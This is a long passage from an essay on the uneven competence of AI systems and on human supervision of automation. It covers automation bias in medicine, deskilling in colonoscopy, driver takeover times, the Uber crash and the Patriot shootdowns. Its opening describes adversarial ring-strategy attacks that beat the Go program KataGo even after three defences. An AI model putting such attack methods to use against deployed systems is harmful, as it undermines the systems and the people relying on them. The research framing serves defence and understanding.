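We can infer almost nothing about KataGo's ordinary strength from these results. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's leading player, beat it in an ordinary game, but only with a two-stone head start worth about 17 points, according to the Chinese newspaper *Yangcheng Evening News* (2026). He had lost the previous game badly with the same head start. The program can be much better than the best human player in normal positions and still lose to a trick that a novice can learn to defend against.

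KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. The retrained KataGo reliably beat the original attacker, but a new attacker using a variant of the ring strategy won 56% of games against the May 2024 version. For the second defence, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo then trained against it. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defence, still won 81% of games when KataGo searched a moderate amount. The third defence, a program built on a different kind of neural network, had the same weakness.

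Researchers suspect the cause is how these Go programs learn. A program that practises only against itself may learn a way of judging groups of stones that works in its own games but fails when a group forms a ring. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that several other leading programs are also vulnerable, so comparing their evaluations would probably not have exposed the mistake.

An attacker searches for positions that the Go program handles badly, but medical cases don't come from such a search. The Go results therefore show that a very strong system can have a large gap in its competence, but not how often ordinary cases will fall into one. They also show that training on known failures may not fix closely related ones, even though people find all the variants of the ring about equally easy to handle.

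### Consultants and the jagged frontier

A general-purpose model can be competent at some tasks in a person's job but not at others. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some had no AI, some had GPT-4, and others had GPT-4 and a short course on how to use it.

About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as listing ideas and writing a press release. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 could do such work well. The other half had to tell a company's chief executive which brand had the most potential for growth, a problem the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance. The sales figures looked complete, but details in the interviews with company staff changed the answer.

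| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Brand problem: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand problem: coherence out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe tasks, the consultants with GPT-4 also got more done and worked about 25% faster. On the brand problem they were wrong more often, though they were free to ignore GPT-4 and had the same documents as everyone else. The course seems to have made wrong answers more common, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). Graders who did not know the right answer found the GPT-4 groups' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong.

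The harm came from a single problem that the researchers had picked because GPT-4 failed at it, so the experiment doesn't measure how often consultants meet such problems or how much using GPT-4 would harm their work over a normal week. But it shows that skilled people working in their own field did not notice that the problem was beyond GPT-4's competence.

The boundary has since moved a long way. Ethan Mollick, one of the experimenters, wrote in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025) that AI had become really good at very hard mathematics, which had been outside the frontier until recently, but was still bad at some fairly simple visual puzzles. A current model might well solve the brand problem. What a consultant learned in 2023 about GPT-4's limits would now be out of date.

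### What people notice and what they misjudge

People can recognise a broken-leg case because they have information the machine did not receive, for example that a patient with a fast pulse has just climbed the stairs. Wong and colleagues recommend bedside checks by nurses and team discussions to sort real alerts from false ones. They did not test how well this works. The checks and discussions would also take a lot of time, because staff in their study would have had to look at 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

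Even without such extra facts, experts can sometimes judge the limits of a machine's competence better than the machine can. In *SciPredict*, human experts rated how feasible it was to predict each experiment's result. The models did better on experiments the experts had rated more predictable, and these ratings were a better guide to the models' accuracy than the models' own confidence. A laboratory could use such ratings to decide which predictions to check.

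Judging a machine by our experience of people works when the same things are hard for both, but misleads us when they are not. We expect someone who can do advanced calculus to be able to do basic calculus, for example. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses a hypothetical example to show how this expectation can lead a more capable model to give its users more wrong answers. Two models are perfect at arithmetic. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. Users soon learn to give the first model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. They trust the second with all three subjects, and if they ask equally many questions on each, it gets a third of them wrong.

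Researchers ran a survey to see how people judge what a language model can do from its earlier answers, and collected almost 19,000 judgements. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers used these judgements to predict which questions people would give to various models. Where mistakes had serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people were predicted to give them, because a few good answers made people too confident. Those models are now old, but the same problem can happen with any model whose successes suggest abilities it lacks.

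People also seem to assume that an AI will choose as a person would. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants' average predictions of an AI's decisions in a series of problems were much closer to people's choices than to the AI's. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes a coding assistant that kept proposing impossible chess positions, although it had already loaded software that could have checked them. A human programmer that skilled would almost certainly have run the check after a few failures, so a supervisor might not think to ask for it.

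Such gaps may arise partly because training rewards the final answer, and models learn the steps towards it unevenly. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) tested this on a small artificial task in which the researchers knew every intermediate quantity needed for a correct answer. Networks trained only on final answers learned some of these quantities unevenly, which explained part of their failures. For a large model, nobody has a list of the intermediate quantities to check.

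The remaining option is to test the model on one's own kind of work, including the parts that seem too easy to need testing. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model's usefulness depends on both its average quality and whether its users can find out where it is reliable. A consultancy could keep a set of old problems with known answers, including some that depend on a detail in an interview, and rerun them whenever the model changes.

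## Why people accept wrong advice from machines

The consultants who took GPT-4's wrong answer to the brand problem showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output even when one's own correct judgement or other evidence contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the research and describes two kinds of error that this bias produces. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because the program marked a harmless scar. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag, such as a cancer on a Philips image with a reassuringly low score.

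### When following a machine is reasonable

People can reason correctly and still accept wrong advice. Suppose a program diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly, a doctor diagnoses 70 correctly, and their errors are independent. If the doctor cannot tell which of the program's answers are wrong, the best policy is to accept all of them. The doctor will then accept ten wrong diagnoses, including about seven that the doctor would have got right alone. Those seven cases would look like blind trust if viewed in isolation, but a doctor who ignored the program would misdiagnose about 27 patients whom the program diagnosed correctly.

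People are at fault when they have evidence that could help them tell a machine's wrong advice from its correct advice but fail to do so. To measure this, researchers need to know how often people switch from a wrong answer when the advice is correct, and how often they keep a right answer when the advice is wrong. Someone who always follows the advice scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

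In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 written questions each. The physicians answered, saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They took the model's advice 64.3% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, and resisted it 64.6% of the time when it was wrong and they had been right.

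The two rates are almost equal, but physicians gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one only 17 times, while they failed to correct a mistake when the model gave the right answer 61 times. The study's counts imply that the model alone was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so these physicians would have done better to accept every answer it gave.

Rejecting good advice is the opposite of automation bias, and researchers often call it algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares a sample from West Point, the American military academy, with members of the public on a task where an AI sometimes contradicted their first answer. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. But the experiment did not count errors of omission, so it may understate automation bias.

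### Five experiments with wrong answers about films

A person who doesn't know the answer can also decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on how AI advice affects that choice. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could always say "I don't know". Some participants could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which was wrong about these details almost every time. After the first experiment the researchers used recordings of its wrong answers, and in the fifth the answer appeared automatically.

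In the first two experiments, people without the AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. People who could consult it declined 6% and 3%. In the other three, the researchers also counted correct answers and put money at stake for half the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining:

| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know": no AI | "I don't know": AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: AI |
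|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With no money at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it. Some people must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out, because the number of correct answers would not have fallen if the AI had only led people to guess where they would otherwise have declined to answer. People were also much more confident with the AI. In the third experiment, their average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without it and 75.9 with it.

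People were more careful when money was at stake. They asked for advice slightly less often (in the fourth experiment, 4.5 times in six instead of 5.3) and got more answers right, but they still declined far less often than people without the AI. As a result, on the fourth experiment's figures, the average participant with the AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for the average participant without it.

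Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they argue that, because the advice was nearly always wrong, sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain the results. Whether delegating is sensible depends on what people have reason to believe, and many will have found that language models know a great deal about films. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right about the others. Someone used to those models could reasonably have trusted the one in the experiment.

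The design also means we can't tell how much harm AI advice does in ordinary use, where most of it may be right. But the results do show that people seldom noticed these answers were wrong, and that once an answer was available, they almost never declined because of their own ignorance. The effect of money suggests that some had doubts but acted on them only when a mistake would cost them money.

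### Pathologists and doctors with faulty advice

Experts judging cases in their own field have more knowledge to draw on. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a program's estimates in front of them. The study used a working program that made its own mistakes. On average, its estimates reduced the experts' typical error from about 14 percentage points to 12.

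Treatment often depends on whether at least 25% of the cells are tumour cells, because a genetic test may miss a mutation if there are fewer. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements (7%), an expert moved from the right side of this threshold to the wrong side, where the program's estimate also lay. In 29, an expert moved to the right side with the program's help. Estimates therefore improved on average, but slightly more switches were harmful than helpful.

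The 7% is a share of all assisted judgements, including those where the program was right. The experts must have switched to a wrong answer more often than that in cases where they had been right and the program was wrong. But they never repeated the task without the program. Estimating cell percentages by eye is difficult, so some of them would probably have gone from a right estimate to a wrong one on a second attempt anyway.

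For half the images, a countdown gave the experts only ten seconds. There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with it and 19.4 without it. With so few cases, that difference could be due to chance. There is better evidence that the experts moved further towards the program's estimate under time pressure.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 in which 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and according to NEJM Clinician about 70% did. One group saw correct recommendations, while the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six for the other group.

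| | Correct advice | Errors in half the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the reasoning scores differed by 14 percentage points. That figure is an average over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those was about 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the difference arose because faulty recommendations misled doctors and how much because those doctors didn't get correct ones.

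Other experiments suggest that wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation in which incorrect AI recommendations made 223 healthcare professionals much less accurate than they were unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) discusses an experiment in which radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 20% to 45%, depending on their experience, when it was wrong. Sánchez treats such results as early signals because they come from single studies in artificial settings.

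### Why wrong advice is hard to resist

People tend to give too much weight to a number they have just seen, even when it is a poor guide, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Rosbach and colleagues found that the pathologists gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the program's when making their final estimates. An expert who thought that 20% of the cells were tumour cells, and then saw an estimate of 35%, would end up at about 27%, on the other side of the threshold, without having decided to trust the program.

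Giving one's own estimate and the program's almost equal weight is about right if the two are equally good and independent, and people usually give other people's advice too little weight. The evidence of bias is that the experts still moved towards the program's estimate when it was poor, though less far.

A machine can also do harm by confirming a person's mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an earlier pathology experiment in which the AI's estimate sometimes matched an expert's mistaken one and entrenched the mistake. Surprisingly, time pressure weakened this effect.

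Accepting advice also saves work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort, and when they viewed AI favourably. Checking one doubtful answer may be worth the effort, but hardly anyone will check every answer if most turn out to be right.

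Language models make it harder to know which answers to check because they usually write about everything with the same assurance, whereas a colleague may hesitate over a weak answer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that this consistent voice gives people outside their own field little to judge an answer by. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers people's standard for deciding that they know enough, but they did not test this against simpler explanations, such as trust in the AI.

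The medical students in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* do not seem to have known when the AI had misled them. After using it, 65 of the 185 students became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups noticed that the AI had changed their minds, since they rated it as more influential than the other students did.

People may also feel less responsible for a decision that a machine has already made. The Pakistani trial's registration lists this diffusion of responsibility as a possible cause of automation bias, but the trial did not measure it. An experiment on school marks provides some indirect evidence for it.

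### The same wrong mark from a colleague and from an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list stated which of the five parts were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. Half the teachers saw an exercise with four correct parts, which made 5 too harsh, and the others saw one with only one correct part, which made 5 too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithm had, then asked them all to give their own.

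When the mark was three points too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it chose marks that were, on average, 1.4 points from the fair mark. Those who thought an algorithm had given it were about 0.3 points further away, a gap 22% larger. When the mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference. So the teachers let harsh marks stand more often when they thought the marks came from AI rather than a colleague, but they did not defer to AI in general.

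The teachers left much of the error uncorrected, whoever they thought had made it. Even with the answers to every part, they left in place nearly half of a three-point mistake they thought was a colleague's. Anchoring on the mark of 5 would explain this, though some teachers may have had their own views about what the exercise deserved.

Goulas and colleagues attribute the extra deference mainly to how able the teachers thought the algorithm was, and partly to how responsible they considered it for the mark. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the researchers asked for these opinions after the teachers had given their marks, and because the teachers on average rated the human marker as more able than the algorithm in both situations. The evidence that the label had an effect is much stronger, because the researchers assigned it at random.

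The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that people who are comfortable with AI will supervise it better.

### What reduces the problem

A measure can reduce automation bias by making people distrust all advice. If the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had ignored the model, they would have kept the 17 right answers they gave up for its wrong ones, but would have missed the 110 errors it helped them correct. A remedy therefore has to improve final decisions when people receive a realistic mix of good and bad advice.

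*Trusting the Tool* reports that people over-rely on AI less when they must decide before seeing its recommendation. But the dermatologists had all answered first, and they still gave way to wrong advice about a third of the time. Deciding first doesn't help when the AI makes the same mistake as the person, and it may make people defend a wrong answer. The order may not matter much for overall accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and co-authors in which doctors used AI as either a first or a second opinion, and both arrangements improved on conventional resources.

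**Training and warnings.** The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. The course did not protect them, but the trial had no untrained group, so they might have done even worse without it. The short course for the Boston consultants did not help with the brand problem either. A warning seems to make people more alert. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of warned participants said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. However, the two groups gave similar estimates of how many errors there had been. A course or a warning can teach people that a model makes mistakes, but they still have to recognise each mistake when they see it.

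Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing by giving a plausible reason for it. In a trial by Jabbour and co-authors, also described in *AI Consilium*, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures showing the basis for the advice did not remove the harm. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares three formats of GPT-4 advice to radiologists, with the model's errors left in. Radiologists did better with step-by-step reasoning than with a bare diagnosis or a list of five possibilities.

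Citations are a kind of explanation that a doctor can check, and Chanda and colleagues found them useful on the whole. The model was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question thought that at least one source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Relying on citations is therefore reasonable, but it fails badly when a source only appears to support a wrong answer:

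| | No source seemed to support the answer | A source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice after being wrong | 34% | 77% |
| Resisted wrong advice after being right | 92% | 35% |

The figures on resistance come from only 48 decisions. They also don't prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds, since physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more favourably.

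Showing people a model's own confidence did little to help them in Fügener and colleagues' experiment. A signal from outside the model may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one on 72 physicians. All of them diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put errors into three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, and a score and traffic light for each recommendation based on the average rating of three other language models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

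This is the most encouraging result of the group, since it comes from a randomised trial with both good and bad advice. But the researchers inserted the errors themselves, and other models may spot those more easily than the mistakes ChatGPT makes by itself. Programs tend to share mistakes, as Steyvers and colleagues found with image classifiers, and the light will be green when all the models are wrong together.

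**Incentives.** In the film experiments, an incentive of ten cents a question raised the share of correct answers among people with the AI by five to seven percentage points, but they still scored well below people without it. Larger stakes might help more, and Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people followed less wrong advice from automated systems when they were held accountable for accuracy. However, doctors are already accountable for their decisions, and a stronger incentive does little to help those who have no time to check a recommendation.

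## Supervising a machine and keeping the skill to take over

In the experiments on wrong advice, each person saw a few cases, and in many of the experiments a large share of the advice was wrong. At work, someone may supervise a machine for years and see it fail only a handful of times. Meanwhile, their attention can lapse and their skills can fade. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why this would cause trouble when people supervised autopilots and industrial plant controllers.

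### Why good automation leaves people a harder job

Designers often regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate whatever they can. The operator gets the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the system and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation, because something has usually gone wrong. But automation removes the practice that maintains this skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while someone out of practice overshoots and has to correct. The out-of-practice operator also finds it hard to tell whether the fault or the clumsy correction is making the plant behave strangely. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on former manual operators,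 whose skills the next generation would never acquire.

Supervising a machine is difficult because people cannot attend for long to a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can signal a problem, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Some managers made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and better than people, operators cannot check its decisions in real time. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

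Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. A 2012 review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies Bainbridge described remained.

The argument applies most strongly to people who only watch the machine. The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial still read every examination, so they kept practising, although they could see the program's score as they read.

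### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

Bainbridge wrote that it is "impossible for even a highly motivated human being" to keep up effective visual attention of this kind for more than about half an hour. This figure comes from the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied the problem for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s because radar operators were missing submarines. Mackworth's volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, one a second, for two hours. They had to press a key whenever the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, which happened twelve times in each half-hour. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each later half-hour.

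The volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps at the end, so "impossible" is too strong. But a supervisor who misses a quarter of a machine's failures is a poor safeguard if a single failure can kill someone.

People also miss things more often when those things are rare, even when they are not tired. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task resembling airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

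A supervisor who reasons perfectly will also let more of a good machine's errors through. Suppose a certain odd reading is 50 times as likely when the machine is wrong as when it is right. The odds that the machine is wrong, once the supervisor has seen the reading, are the earlier odds multiplied by 50:

| How often the machine is wrong | Chance that it is wrong after the odd reading |
|---|---|
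| 1 time in 10 | 85% |
| 1 time in 100 | 34% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 5% |

The supervisor should override the worst of these machines, but overriding the best would be a mistake 19 times in 20. The supervisor therefore needs much stronger evidence to override the best machines, and will miss errors that show only faint signs. A 5% chance of error may still justify a closer look if looking takes little effort or the error would be a disaster.

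A more reliable machine can still be safer even if its supervisor misses a larger share of its errors. If the machine's errors fall from 100 to 1 in every 10,000 cases, and the share that the supervisor misses rises from 7% to 30%, the number of uncaught errors falls from 7 to 0.3. But it is a mistake to judge whether the machine and supervisor together are safe enough by assuming that the supervisor will catch as large a share of rare errors as of common ones.

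### Taking over a car

Partly automated cars steer and brake by themselves, but a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary. That person must notice that something is wrong, understand the situation, decide what to do and do it.

Researchers usually measure the time from a warning to the driver's first steering or braking. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Most of the studies used simulators, and many confronted drivers with an emergency. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton let 26 drivers take over a simulated car in their own time, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 if they had been reading.

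A driver may take the wheel before understanding the traffic. Christian Gold and colleagues warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but generally less well. Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer stably again after taking over. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels more than a kilometre in 40 seconds.

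All these times start with a warning, which a system can give only if it detects its own failure. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the situation is beyond control, and recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

In March 2018 a test car that Uber was developing killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car was driving itself with one operator on board to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which published its investigation in 2019, reconstructed the last seconds:

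| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It kept changing the classification and failed to predict her path |
| 1.2 | It recognised the danger, but held back its response for a second in case this was a false alarm |
| About 1 | The operator looked up from a phone |
| 0.2 | The system sounded a warning |
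| 0.02 | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

Judging by the simulator average, a driver watching the road could have responded in 5.6 seconds, but nobody could have responded in 0.2 seconds. The system could not hand over to the operator earlier because it did not recognise that there was a problem. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road where there was no crossing.

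The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the operators in each car from two to one.

Bainbridge advised automating the response to failures that develop within seconds. If no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the system should not be built. People are more useful when failures develop slowly. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, and someone who takes over from a machine needs a similar chance to catch up.

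### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence on whether using AI weakens a skill comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies. The doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, programs that mark suspicious spots on the screen raised this rate by about eight percentage points.

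*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced an AI program for colonoscopy in late 2021. The program was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could see how doctors who were used to it performed without it. They compared these unassisted examinations with ones from the three months before the centres introduced the program. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

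| | Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the program | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, program off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, program on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the program, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The later period included more men, and men have more adenomas, so one would have expected the rate to rise slightly.

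However, this was an observational study, and the Polish screening programme stopped for a year on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the later period. The centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that tired or hurried doctors may have found fewer adenomas. That is possible, but the study counted only diagnostic examinations, so some of the increase will have replaced the suspended screening work.

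A more serious worry is that the kind of patient may have changed. Even with the program on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. Patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. Deskilling could also explain the result, if the program only partly made up for doctors searching less carefully.

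Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience can lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment that gives some support to this idea, in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI. Someone who gets used to waiting for the AI's marks may search less thoroughly on a day without them. It should be easier to correct a habit than to rebuild a lost skill, though patients are no better off until the habit is corrected.

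It is unclear how much harm the missed adenomas would have done. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after), but both figures rest on few cases.

If the fall was real, it also affects how we should read trials of these programs. The 25.3% with the program looks like an improvement on the 22.4% without it in the later period, but not on the 28.4% from before the program arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group were also using it on other days.

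### Does the loss last?

Sánchez searched for direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI and found only the Polish study. A later Norwegian trial looked for a lasting loss and did not find one. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had a program, while they used it and after the researchers had taken it away. They counted the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

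| | Before | With the program | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but the remaining gain almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each examination. Three doctors with below-average rates did very few examinations in the last period, which raised the group's rate.

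Pedersen and colleagues think both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Deskilling might then fade once doctors stop using AI. There are other ways to reconcile the results. The program did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian count also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which a less careful search might be most likely to miss.

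Some evidence suggests that doctors search less well without AI during periods when they use it regularly, but there is little evidence that they permanently lose the skill. Both studies followed doctors who could already perform colonoscopies without AI. Bainbridge worried more about the next generation, and there is little evidence on trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees taught with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those taught without it, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

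### Keeping in practice

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, argue that some loss of practice is acceptable. If a program reliably spots polyps, doctors can give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. The loss becomes unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills its doctors will need when the program is missing or wrong. The letter recommends regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. These records seem essential, because a hospital that measured only assisted work could not detect a decline in unassisted skill.

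In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for better trials. Practising on patients with the program switched off also means missing some polyps. By the Norwegian figures, a less experienced doctor would find a polyp in about eight fewer patients out of every 100. Practising on simulators or recorded examinations would avoid this, but it would help only if the skill carries over to real patients.

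Airlines have had longer to study the problem. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and fly by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Two years later, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reported a test of 126 airline pilots flying a landing approach by hand. Those with more recent practice did better. The researchers did not assign the practice at random, so other differences between the pilots could explain part of the gap.

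Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and using simulators where that was impossible. Operators may welcome the chance to take control. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night to stop them from switching the process to manual. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so operators need practice in solving unfamiliar problems as well as in following procedures for known ones.

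Attention can be trained too. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of searching with common targets and immediate feedback. Bainbridge warned against making a real system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Exercises avoid this problem if operators know the faults are part of the training.

### Patriot missiles in 2003

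The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects in the sky, classifies them and can fire at them with very little human involvement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one unit hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another unit hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado. The Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the unit's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not consult the wider picture of who was flying where. Their training had covered threats in general but had not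 focused on those expected from Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

The crew had the power to overrule the machine but almost no information to help them decide whether to do it. Nobody could have recognised a broken-leg case (described in the earlier sections) because the relevant fact never reached the people deciding.

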